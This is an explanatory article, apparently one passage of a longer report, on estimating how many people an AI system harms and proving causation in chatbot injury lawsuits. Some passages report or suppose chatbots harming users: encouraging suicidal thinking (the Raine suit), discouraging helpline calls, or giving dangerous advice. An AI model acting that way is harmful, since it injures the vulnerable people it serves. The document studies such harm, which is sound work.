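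Ordinary variation in people's weeks causes the same problem as a model's random answers. Suppose that everyone has a 30% chance of a bad week, with or without the chatbot. In a trial with one week on the chatbot and one week off it, 21% of people would have a bad week only while using it, even though the chatbot harms nobody. Repeating the switch reduces this problem only slowly. Even after 20 weeks with the chatbot and 20 without, the estimated difference in one person's rate of bad weeks would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

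For many of the harms that worry safety teams most, neither design works. A person who has died can't then try the baseline, and an emergency admission may change someone's health or behaviour for months.

### Combining several trials

*The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, by Peng Wu and Xiaojie Mao, shows how several ordinary trials can identify the harm rate without observing anyone twice. The trial populations must differ in how often bad outcomes occur without the system. The method also assumes that, among people who would fare the same without the system, the chance of a bad outcome with it is the same in every trial.

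Let h be the share of people the system harms among those who would otherwise be fine, and k the share who still do badly among those who would otherwise do badly. These two shares must be the same in every trial. Suppose that the company behind the health assistant runs a second trial with sicker people, in which 40% have an emergency admission without the assistant and 22% have one with it. The two trials give two equations:

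- first trial: 8% = 90% × h + 10% × k
- second trial: 22% = 60% × h + 40% × k

The only solution is h = 3.3% and k = 50%, so the assistant harms 3% of people in the first trial (90% × 3.3%) and 2% in the second. If it harmed nobody, k would be 80%, and the second trial's admission rate would have been 32%.

The result is much less certain if the trials have similar baseline rates. If the second trial's baseline rate were 12% instead of 40%, an error of half a percentage point in its admission rate with the assistant would move the estimated harm rate in the first trial from 3% to either 0.75% or 5.25%. Randomly splitting one trial in two does not help, because both halves have the same true baseline rate.

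With three or more trials, the company can test the assumption by checking whether one pair of values for h and k fits all of them. Wu and Mao stress that passing this test shows only a lack of evidence against the assumption. The assumption could be false if the trials used different versions of the assistant, or if the sicker people had conditions that the assistant handled unusually badly.

*Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) applies the same idea within one trial, using groups defined by a covariate instead of separate trials. With the earlier figures for frail people and everyone else, the equations give a harm rate of about 0.45%, within the range of 0% to 3.6%. With the figures for people with and without a long-term illness, k would have to be negative, so the assumption must be false. The paper argues that the assumption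 could hold exactly only in unusual settings, so it is important to check how much the answer changes when the assumption is slightly wrong.

### Simulated patients and shared random seeds

Patient world models are programs that generate the course of a patient's illness under different treatments, and researchers use them to simulate clinical trials. A researcher can run a simulated patient with treatment A, rewind, and run the same patient with treatment B, which seems to solve the whole problem of observing both outcomes. To keep everything else equal, researchers usually reuse the random seed, a number that makes the computer repeat the same sequence of random draws.

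Qi and Xiong show that this builds in a causal assumption. Their model has two stages:

1. The initial treatment puts the patient in one of several intermediate health states. The simulator gives the probability of each state under A and under B.
2. All patients then get the same further care, and each state carries a known risk of a bad outcome.

Each patient also has a fixed response to every state, including the ones they never reach. If both treatments would lead a patient to the same state, the patient's outcome is the same under both treatments. The basic model assumes that the two stages are independent, so the states a patient would reach are unrelated to how they would respond to them.

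The main example has three states, equally likely under either treatment, and the risk in each is one half. Suppose first that half of patients do badly in every state and the other half do well in every state. The choice of treatment then makes no difference to anyone, so the harm rate is zero.

Now suppose that every patient does badly in one or two of the three states, and that all six patterns are equally common. Suppose also that A and B always lead a patient to different states. The table shows what happens to patients who would reach state 1 with A and state 2 with B.

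| States in which the patient does badly | With A (state 1) | With B (state 2) | Effect of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | Bad | Fine | Harmed |
| 2 only | Fine | Bad | Helped |
| 3 only | Fine | Fine | None |
| 1 and 2 | Bad | Bad | None |
| 1 and 3 | Bad | Fine | Harmed |
| 2 and 3 | Fine | Bad | Helped |

Treatment A harms patients with two of the six patterns, who make up a third of all patients, and the other pairs of states give the same result. The predictions are still the same as those of the first mechanism. Under either treatment, a third of patients reach each state, and half of those in each state do badly.

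The simulator's code determines which mechanism it uses. A common way to simulate a risk is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record a bad outcome if the number is below the risk. If the program reuses that number for both treatments, and the risk is one half in every state, each patient gets the same outcome under both. The simulator will then show that A harms nobody, even if A does harm some real patients. Qi and Xiong prove that reusing the number always gives the lowest harm rate that the risks allow, however the first stage pairs up the states.

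### How far the harm rate could rise

With trial data alone, the upper bound on the harm rate in this example would be one half, because half of patients do badly under each treatment. Knowing about the intermediate states lowers that bound to one third. Each patient has only two possible outcomes across three states, so at least two states must share an outcome. A and B can therefore lead to different outcomes for at most two thirds of patients. Since the average effect is zero, half of those patients are harmed and half are helped.

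This lower ceiling depends on the model's assumptions, and Qi and Xiong use two numbers to relax them:

- **ρ (rho)** limits how strongly the two stages can depend on each other. An unrecorded trait such as frailty might affect both the state a patient reaches and how they respond to it. Formally, ρ is the most that this dependence can change the probability of any event, compared with independent stages.
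- **δ (delta)** limits the share of patients whose outcome in a given state would depend on which treatment they had first. A drug might, for instance, leave lasting damage that the recorded state doesn't capture.

The harm rate in the example can then take any value from zero up to:

ceiling = min{1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2}

| ρ + δ | Highest possible harm rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 38.3% |
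| 0.2 | 43.3% |
| 1/3 or more | 50% |

The sum is divided by two because any additional patients whose outcomes differ must again split evenly between harmed and helped. Once ρ and δ add up to one third, knowing the intermediate states no longer lowers the ceiling. The formula is exact only for this symmetric example. For other cases, Qi and Xiong provide valid limits, though these may be wider than necessary.

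Observational data generally can't reveal ρ or δ, so someone has to choose them, just as an analyst has to choose a correlation between the two outcomes in a trial. Qi and Xiong's audit is designed to expose that choice:

1. State what is known about the states, the risks in each state and, if available, the overall risk under each treatment.
2. Calculate the range of harm rates under the basic model.
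3. Show how the range changes as ρ and δ increase.
4. Label each range as exact or possibly too wide, and keep examples of mechanisms that reach its ends.
5. Compare the result with simpler methods that use the same information or the same number of observations.
6. Publish null results and everything needed to repeat the calculation.

The paper's own tests on public simulators gave mostly null results. They included 120 versions of EpiCare, a simulator of long-term treatment, with just over a million patients each. These versions showed almost no dependence between the stages, even when patients had lasting individual traits. The basic model's independence assumption therefore seems reasonable for EpiCare, but these results don't show that it is reasonable for real patients.

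In a widely used sepsis simulator, the intermediate state records the initial treatment. Patients given different treatments therefore almost never reach the same state, and the full model gave no narrower range than a simpler method that considers each pair of states separately. Qi and Xiong found that the full model improved on the simpler method only after they modified EpiCare, and it lowered the upper end of the range by at most 11 percentage points.

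The audit also needs a lot of data. With 100 observations per group, a simpler method that ignored the intermediate states gave narrower ranges in all six test settings, but with 10,000, the full method did better in five of the six. The audit probably won't narrow the range much, but it can keep developers from treating a simulator's seed as evidence that nobody is harmed.

### Direct and indirect harm

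A mediator is an intermediate step through which a system affects an outcome. Real trials can record mediators too, and Xie and Li use them to narrow the range of harm rates. Suppose the health assistant can affect admissions only by changing whether people phone an out-of-hours doctor, and that 3% of people phone without it and 2% with it. Then at most 5% of people could phone in one case but not the other, and the assistant can't change anyone else's outcome.

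The shares of people harmed and helped therefore add up to at most 5%. The trial shows that the share helped is 2 percentage points larger than the share harmed, so the assistant harms at most 1.5% of people. The trial alone gives an upper limit of 8%. If the assistant could also affect another 1% of people in some other way, the limit would be 2% instead of 1.5%. This is a large improvement for an uncommon outcome, but the company would have to justify the claim that the assistant has almost no other effects.

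Yan and colleagues use mediators to ask how harm happens. They separate two kinds:

- **Direct harm:** the system would make a person worse off even if the mediator stayed as it would have been under the baseline.
- **Indirect harm:** a person who has the system is worse off because it changed the mediator.

Their example has two groups of equal size. Applied to the health assistant, it looks like this:

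| | Without the assistant | With the assistant, but phoning as they would without it | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Fine | Bad | Fine |
| Group 2 | Bad | Fine | Bad |

In Group 1, the assistant's advice alone would put people in hospital, but the assistant also prompts them to phone a doctor, who corrects the mistake. In Group 2, the advice alone would keep people out of hospital, but the assistant also discourages them from phoning a doctor, and they are admitted. The total harm rate is zero because everyone ends up as they would have without the assistant, but direct harm affects half the people and indirect harm affects the other half.

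The distinction matters when a developer changes the product. An update that stopped the assistant from influencing phone calls would harm everyone in Group 1, even though the previous version harmed nobody.

Measuring each of the two kinds of harm is harder than measuring the total, because nobody is ever in the situation the middle column describes. To estimate how common bad outcomes would be there, the company has to assume that it has recorded everything that affects both phone calls and admissions. Randomly assigning the assistant doesn't guarantee this, since people still decide whether to phone. Even under that assumption, Yan and colleagues can give only a range for each kind of harm, using Makarov's bounds. For a planned update, the company could instead add a third group to its trial that gets the assistant without the prompts to phone.

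## Whether the AI caused a particular person's injury

The harm rate describes a whole population, but a court has to decide about one person. If someone has a mental health crisis after using a chatbot and sues the company that made it, the court needs to know whether that person would have avoided the crisis without the chatbot. The probability of necessity is the share of users who had the bad outcome who would have avoided it without the system.

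The probability that an injured user would have been unharmed without the AI, called the probability of necessity, can be high even for a very safe product. If a chatbot causes a crisis in one of every million users and no other user has one, the harm rate is one in a million but the probability of necessity is 100%. The probability can also be low for a dangerous product. If half of an assistant's users go to hospital and the assistant caused a tenth of those admissions, it harmed 5% of its users, but any given admitted user would probably have gone anyway.

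### What a trial implies about an injured user

In a hypothetical trial, 0.5% of people with a chatbot have a crisis within a year, compared with 0.3% of the control group. That is 500 and 300 people per 100,000. At most 300 of the 500 would have had a crisis without the chatbot, so at least 200 would not have had one. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 200 out of 500, or 40%. It could be as high as 100%, as these two populations show.

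| Per 100,000 people | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmed | 200 | 500 |
| Helped | 0 | 300 |
| Badly off either way | 300 | 0 |
| Fine either way | 99,500 | 99,200 |
| Crises with the chatbot | 500 | 500 |
| Crises without it | 300 | 300 |
| Probability of necessity | 40% | 100% |

When chance decides who gets the system, Tian and Pearl's bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* are simply the bounds on the harm rate divided by b1:

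- floor = max(0, b1 − b0) / b1
- ceiling = min(b1, 1 − b0) / b1

The ceiling is 100% unless b0 and b1 add up to more than 100%. For a rare injury, the overall results of a trial can therefore never show that the system probably did not cause a given case. Even for the health assistant, which reduced admissions from 10% to 8%, the probability that it caused a given user's admission could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

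The probability equals 40% only under monotonicity, which here means that the chatbot prevents no crises. Suppose instead that it prevents 100 by persuading people to get help in time. Then only 200 of the 300 people who would have had a crisis without it still have one, so it must have caused the other 300 of the 500 crises, or 60%. If it prevented only 50, the probability would be 50%. So if the company argues that its chatbot prevents many crises, and the trial results stay the same, it is also arguing that the chatbot caused more of the crises that did happen.

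Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from about 6% to 62%.

### When people choose to use the chatbot

Someone who sues has usually chosen to use the product, and people who make that choice may differ from the average trial participant. A company can allow for this by combining the trial with usage logs, as it can for the harm rate. Let f again be the rate of bad outcomes when people choose freely, and let u be the share of the whole population who used the system and had the bad outcome. Tian and Pearl's bounds are then:

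- floor = max(0, (f − b0) / u)
- ceiling = the smaller of 1 and (1 − b0 − n) / u, where n is the share who did not use the system and were fine

As in the health assistant example, f − b0 is the net number of bad outcomes that the system adds among its users, as a share of the population. Neither formula uses the trial's b1, because b1 depends partly on how non-users would fare with the system, which is irrelevant to a user's injury.

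The next table shows two ways 100,000 people might divide into users and non-users of the chatbot after the trial above. In both, half of them use it, and 300 of the 100,000 would have a crisis if nobody used it.

| | People at risk seek out the chatbot | People at risk avoid it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crises among users | 250 | 200 |
| Crises among non-users | 100 | 250 |
| Users' crises if nobody had the chatbot | 200 | 50 |
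| Crises the chatbot adds among users | 50 | 150 |
| Lowest probability of necessity | 20% | 75% |

A lawyer who compared only users with non-users would get both cases wrong. In the first, users have crises 2.5 times as often as non-users, which would suggest at least a 60% chance that the chatbot caused a given user's crisis. In the second, users have fewer crises than non-users, so the chatbot would look protective.

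Tian and Pearl give an extreme example, using their invented painkiller that terminally ill patients avoid. The family of a man who chose the drug and died sues the manufacturer. The drug trial alone gives a floor of only 12.5% for the probability of necessity. But in ordinary use, non-users who died make up 1.4% of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. These non-users account for every death that would have happened if nobody had taken the drug, so every user who died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

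Such results are fragile because the formula divides by u, which is tiny when few users have the bad outcome. If the true death rate without the painkiller were 1.45% instead of 1.4%, the floor would fall from 100% to 50%. A slight mismatch between the trial and the records could therefore decide the case.

### "More likely than not"

In American civil cases, the person suing usually has to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) divides this task in two for cases about drugs and toxic substances. The person suing has to prove general causation, that the exposure can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, that it caused their injury.

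Their main example is loosely based on a real case about Lipitor, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A woman developed diabetes after taking it for several years. Studies of large groups could help to show whether the drug can cause diabetes. But she also had a diabetic parent, a high body-mass index and high blood pressure, and she was at an age when the risk increases. An expert who wanted to testify that the drug caused her diabetes would have to rely largely on the same group studies. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for a manual used by judges, describes general causation as the focus of epidemiology.

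Courts have often handled this problem with a rule of thumb that the relative risk, b1 divided by b0, must exceed two. In a trial where the bad outcome is more common with the system, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk), which exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds two. The chatbot's relative risk is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, so an injured user would fail this test.

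*Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification of the Effect of Seat Belt Non-Use in Crash-Related Litigation* applies the rule to claims that a seat belt would have prevented an injury. If 15% of unbelted people and 10% of belted people suffer the injury, the relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives 33%. The paper concludes that this evidence does not support an opinion that a belt would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

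The threshold matters because courts usually award all of the damages or none. Sanders and colleagues note that most courts have resisted proposals to award part of the damages when the evidence falls short of the threshold. If all 500 people in the chatbot example sued with only the trial as evidence, they would all lose, even though the chatbot caused at least 200 of their crises. If 240 people in the control group had had a crisis instead of 300, the floor would be 52%, and all 500 could win, though the chatbot might have caused only 260 of the crises.

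### Why a relative risk below two doesn't disprove causation

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, partly in work with James Robins, has long objected to how experts and courts use this formula. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls it a common error to treat the formula's fraction as the probability of causation without qualification. The error had become so widespread that judicial precedents and legislation incorporated it.

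One problem is that a product can injure some people while preventing injury in others. The probability of necessity can then be much higher than the 40% in the chatbot example, which is only the lowest possible value. *Probabilities of Causation* therefore calls the courts' rule conservative. In a trial, a relative risk above two puts the probability above 50%, but with a lower relative risk it could still be above 50%.

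According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows how relative risk can miss this, using an example of two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survives. Half of each group has died by the end, so the relative risk is one, even though the exposure brought forward the only death in the exposed group.

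The same could happen in the chatbot trial, which counts crises over a year. If the chatbot prevented no crises and brought forward the 300 that would have happened later that year anyway, it would be a legal cause of all 500. To say that the probability is 40%, an expert has to assume that the chatbot neither prevents crises nor brings any forward. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that a relative risk above two is necessary for proof only under restrictive biological assumptions, which are not known to hold for any important disease.

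Defenders of the rule can accept all of this and reply that the claimant has the burden of proof. The seat-belt paper takes roughly this position, since it doesn't deny that belts reduce injuries in similar crashes. If the only evidence is a trial that puts the probability between 40% and 100%, the claimant hasn't shown that it is above 50%, so it seems reasonable for the claimant to lose.

But that reply justifies only a finding that the claimant failed to prove causation. It doesn't justify the company's expert testifying that the chatbot probably did not cause the crisis, or a court dismissing a claim without looking at other evidence about the person. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, says that when the relative risk is below two, epidemiological evidence alone does not settle whether causation is more likely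 than not, but it may do so in combination with other evidence.

A relative risk above two isn't always enough either. The same comment requires that nothing about the claimant make causation more or less likely than it is for the group in the study. The National Academies reproduce a passage from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that likewise warns courts against turning scientific principles into rigid rules about causation.

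### From group evidence to one person

Philip Dawid, David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg argued in 2014 that courts and scientists often work on different problems. Scientists mostly study the effects of causes, such as how many more people would have a crisis if everyone used a chatbot. A court in an injury case tries to determine the cause of an effect that has already happened. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best and most extensive data on the effects of causes generally narrow the probability of causation only to a range.

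Information about the person can still change that range a great deal. Suppose 5% of participants in the chatbot trial had a crisis before the trial began.

| Per 100,000 people | Crises with the chatbot | Crises without it | Relative risk | Lowest probability of necessity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier crisis (5,000) | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0% |
| No earlier crisis (95,000) | 300 | 100 | 3 | 67% |
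| Everyone | 500 | 300 | 1.67 | 40% |

A participant with no earlier crisis could now show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their crisis. For a participant with an earlier crisis, the probability that the chatbot caused the new one could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Using another characteristic, such as age, might change both figures again, so each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for the grouping that favors it. Xie and Li show that their method for narrowing the range of possible harm rates also works for the probability of necessity, so an analyst can combine several characteristics instead of choosing one.

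Sanders and colleagues recommend that courts begin with a correct diagnosis, then consider whether the alleged cause could produce the injury, and then weigh it against competing causes in the particular case. They stress that this last step requires statistical reasoning and can't be just a process of elimination. Dawid and colleagues mention the more drastic option of prohibiting expert testimony on specific causation and leaving that question to the jury.

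In chatbot cases, unlike most cases about toxic substances, the exposure leaves a transcript. It might show that the user was planning to call a helpline until the chatbot discouraged it, or that the user ignored the chatbot's advice throughout. Such evidence could move a reasonable estimate well above or below what the trial suggests for an average user. But the transcript doesn't show what the person would have done without those conversations.

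An earlier illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Some people might have a crisis only if they are depressed and also use the chatbot. For them, both causes are necessary, so the probability of necessity is 100% for each and can't be used to divide the blame. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* sets out a procedure for workers' illnesses that divides responsibility between work-related and other factors. A chatbot's share under such a procedure might be small even if the crisis would not have happened without it.

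### Suits over chatbots

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

That defence concerns what would have happened under the baseline. Earlier suicidal thoughts can make it more likely that someone would have died anyway, but they can also make a person more vulnerable to what a chatbot writes. A general study of users could show which effect is larger on average, but it would have to be huge. If 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide in a year, roughly the American rate, a trial would need nearly 170,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

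The baseline also depends on the legal claim. If a family argues that a chatbot had a defective design, the relevant alternative may be a safer version of the same chatbot. In the invented trial, if 0.4% of people would have a crisis with a safer version, the floor would be 20% instead of 40%. If only 0.2% would, because the safer version was good at getting people to seek help, the floor would be 60%. A trial that compared the chatbot only with no chatbot could not distinguish between these cases.

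US state attorneys general have also sued over chatbots, and some of their claims concern misleading statements about safety. These claims depend mainly on whether what the company told the public was false or gave a false impression. A state can generally seek penalties, or an order to stop the practice, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular person's injury. For example, internal tests in which a chatbot often gave dangerous answers could contradict a promise that it was safe for children, even if nobody could identify a child who had acted on those answers.

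Even if a court were certain that a chatbot caused one user's crisis, that wouldn't show that the company had misled anyone if it had described the risk accurately. A suit can combine deception and injury claims, and a state that wants compensation for injuries may still have to prove what caused them. A failure-to-warn claim usually requires proof of individual causation too, because the family has to show that a warning would have made a difference.

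### When EU courts can presume causation

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes some claims over defective products easier to prove. It treats software as a product, even if a company supplies it free in the course of business. People can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.

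The directive covers only products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so courts may have to decide whether a new version of an existing chatbot counts as a new product. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from the 9 December given in the original text. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

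Under Article 10, the claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts must presume the causal link in two situations:

- **Typical damage:** the claimant has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty:** the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

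When proof is excessively difficult, courts can presume the defect in the same way, or both the defect and the link. Mondaq's *Defective by design* lists factors that a court might consider, including machine learning, the amount of data that needs analysis and a complicated causal chain. A claim over a chatbot could involve all three, but the court must still consider any evidence the company has disclosed, and the claimant must show that the link is likely. The directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely".

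Disclosure may matter as much as the presumptions. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. This could include safety tests, chat records or trial results for people like the claimant. If the company fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the damage.

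The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but for a rare injury, a trial's overall results aren't enough. Even if crises are less common with the chatbot, the probability of necessity could still be as high as 100%. The company would need an assumption about how each person's outcomes with and without the chatbot are related, or evidence about the individual. For example, records might show that the crisis began before the claimant first used the chatbot, or that the claimant never received the kind of answer that made the chatbot defective.

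A presumption therefore determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't change the probability that the AI caused the injury. An injured user whose only evidence was that this probability lay between 40% and 100% would probably lose in an American court. An EU court would have to rule for the user on causation if it found the link likely but excessively difficult to prove, unless the company rebutted the presumption. If all 500 people in the example won this way, the chatbot might still have caused only 200 of their crises, so the number of successful claims would not be an estimate of how many people it harmed.

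## Whether the harm rate is the right thing to measure

The harm rate is based on one definition of harm, that a system harms a person if they do worse with it than they would have under the baseline. Some statisticians think this definition is useless for making decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A rival definition from computer science implies that this one excludes some people whom a system clearly injured. More data would not settle either disagreement.

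### Three definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. They give each outcome a utility, a score for how good it is for the person. The harm is how much higher the person's utility would have been under some default action, or zero if it would not have been higher. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average harm across a population is the harm rate. This definition assumes there is a fact about what would have happened to each person.

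Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm, which the harm rate measures, with interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. The relevant features are those a doctor can record before treatment and that show which option does better on average. The premise is that only quantities an experiment could reveal should guide decisions. Under this definition, an experiment can show that a treatment harms a group, but not how many people it harms.

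The computer scientists and philosophers Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a third definition, which requires that the action actually caused the bad outcome. In Richens and colleagues' summary of the simple cases, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of utility and another available action would have left them better off. For harder cases, the definition uses a formal theory of causation under which an action can count as a cause even when something else would have produced the same outcome. An investigator therefore needs to know how the outcome came about.

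### A treatment that saves some people and kills others

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If neither treatment's effect depends on whether the patient would have survived untreated, the results are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
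|---|---:|---:|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

Neither treatment is harmful under the interventionist definition, because each raises survival by 30 percentage points. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients under the counterfactual definition and 20% under the causal definition, if survival is the default. The causal figure is higher because it includes everyone the treatment kills, even the half who would otherwise have died of the disease.

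A chatbot can raise the same question. Suppose it wrongly tells a user to stop taking a medicine, and the user falls ill. Without the chatbot, the user would have found the same bad advice on a website. The chatbot therefore did no counterfactual harm compared with no chatbot, and if all its users were in this position, it would do no interventionist harm either. But the user never saw the website. If we hold that fact fixed, the user would not have fallen ill without the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot harmed the user under the causal definition.

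The causal definition can raise the upper limit that a trial places on the harm rate. In the example with frail participants, that limit was 3.6%, because most of the frail people in hospital would have gone there anyway. The causal definition could count those people as harmed, so the limit returns to 8%, the share of all participants with the assistant who were admitted to hospital. The lower limit stays the same, since an action that makes the difference to an outcome also causes it. For rare injuries, the upper limit was already the share of people injured, so switching definitions hardly affects it.

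Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. They are defending a rival definition, but the second objection matters for chatbots because an investigator would need a causal model of a long conversation. They also argue that a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths can handle the puzzling cases.

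### Choosing the baseline

Whether a system has harmed someone can depend on the baseline, and no experiment could show which baseline a developer should use. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline that fits the question. They would compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. Interventionist harm also needs a baseline, usually the standard of care, so the choice of baseline is no reason to prefer either definition.

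The causal definition replaces the baseline with a default level of utility, which helps separate harming people from failing to benefit them. A company that doesn't give everyone its premium product leaves people worse off than they could have been, but it doesn't push them below any level they were entitled to expect. Someone still has to set the default. For a user who was already severely depressed, it could be good health or their condition before they used the chatbot, and the choice may determine whether the chatbot harmed them.

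### The case for counting people harmed

An action's average gain in utility over the default equals its average benefit minus its average harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker who cares only about average utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. They think doctors would prefer Treatment 1, and that an AI system should be able to act on the same preference. They propose subtracting an extra penalty for harm from the utility that the system maximises.

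They compare this penalty with ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

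An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the clever trade, even though the trade can only help Alice. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats all market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's average return, and it makes the clever trade if the penalty is large enough.

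The researchers also applied the penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, using data from several trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. But the trials did not show how each patient would have fared on another dose. The researchers estimated this with the model, which assumes that a patient's deviations from the average carry over from one dose to another.

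### What an AI system can't learn from outcomes

The most ambitious claim in *Counterfactual harm* is a theorem about factual objectives, which score an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome that followed. Standard methods for training AI systems use such objectives, including scores learned from human feedback. The paper defines an action as strictly harmful if another action would do less harm and have at least as high an average utility.

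According to the theorem, for every factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a system maximising that objective can choose strictly harmful actions, even if the developer retrains it under the new conditions. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, none of which has a worst result at least as good as another's best.

The two treatments show why. Suppose developers want the system to avoid Treatment 2, so they score a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. The system then chooses Treatment 1, as they intended. Later, conditions change and the treatments swap effects: Treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while Treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Survival is still 80% with either, so the new training data look the same as the old. The system keeps choosing Treatment 1, which now kills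 people who would have lived.

The theorem shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't give developers a way to train a safer system, because calculating the harm penalty requires the information that outcomes leave out. Detailed evidence about mechanisms, such as autopsies that distinguish deaths caused by a drug from deaths caused by the disease, might supply some of it. Otherwise, developers have to make the same kind of untestable assumption that an analyst needs to calculate a single harm rate from a trial.

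*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that act as if they had an internal causal model of the world. It reports a proof that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how much harm such a system expects its decisions to do. A developer who had trained a system to avoid counterfactual harm therefore couldn't confirm just by watching its choices that it judged harm correctly.

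### Mueller and Pearl's argument and the reply

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend the counterfactual measure by arguing that a doctor should ideally treat only patients whom the treatment would help, since treating anyone else is wasteful at best and harmful at worst. Because doctors can't identify these patients in advance, Mueller and Pearl judge a treatment by the shares of people it would help and harm. They compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which nobody can measure but they consider indispensable for analysing real quantities.

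Their main evidence is the invented drug. It looked equally good for men and women in a trial, but adding data on patients' own choices showed that it harmed a fifth of men. They argue that an analyst looking only at average effects would miss this harm. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the data on choices. With those data, an interventionist analysis also finds the harm, because the drug raises the death rate among men who would choose not to take it.

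Sarvet and Stensrud proved that if both analyses use the same trial, or the same trial and records of people's choices, either both detect harm or neither does. This is because the lower bound on the harm rate is above zero only if at least one group does worse on average.

This result undermines the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm. It leaves open how many people a system harms and whether that number should affect a decision.

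### The case for using averages alone

Dawid and Senn hold that the harm rate is not the right thing to measure. A doctor who is missing a test result has to act on the average over the possible results, and guessing the result adds nothing. In their view, what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment is just another missing fact. They also doubt that such facts exist, since that would seem to require every patient's future to be settled before treatment. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's approach to personalised medicine "utterly meaningless".

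Their simplest argument is ethical. Choosing the treatment with the better average, given everything known about the patient, produces the most recoveries, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently produces fewer. For example, someone who demands that a treatment help at least three times as many people as it harms would withhold Mueller and Pearl's drug from men, and their survival rate would be 21% instead of 49%.

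Sarvet and Stensrud add an argument from medical practice. Suppose large trials find two treatments equally good on average, but some patients would do better with the first and others with the second. Whichever one a doctor prescribes will harm some patients compared with the other. Yet nobody would accuse the doctor of violating "first, do no harm", because either choice meets the standard of due care. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that the principle, as doctors apply it, can't simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm.

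Whether a decision needs the harm rate depends on how the decision-maker weighs harm against benefit. Suppose that harming one person counts as much as helping w people. The value of a system is then:

share helped − w × share harmed = (b0 − b1) − (w − 1) × harm rate

If w is 1, the harm rate cancels out and the average effect is enough to decide whether a system is worth having, but if w is larger, the harm rate matters too. The health assistant reduces admissions by 2 percentage points, so with w = 2 it is worth having only if it harms fewer than 2% of people. Its trial results are consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0% to 8%.

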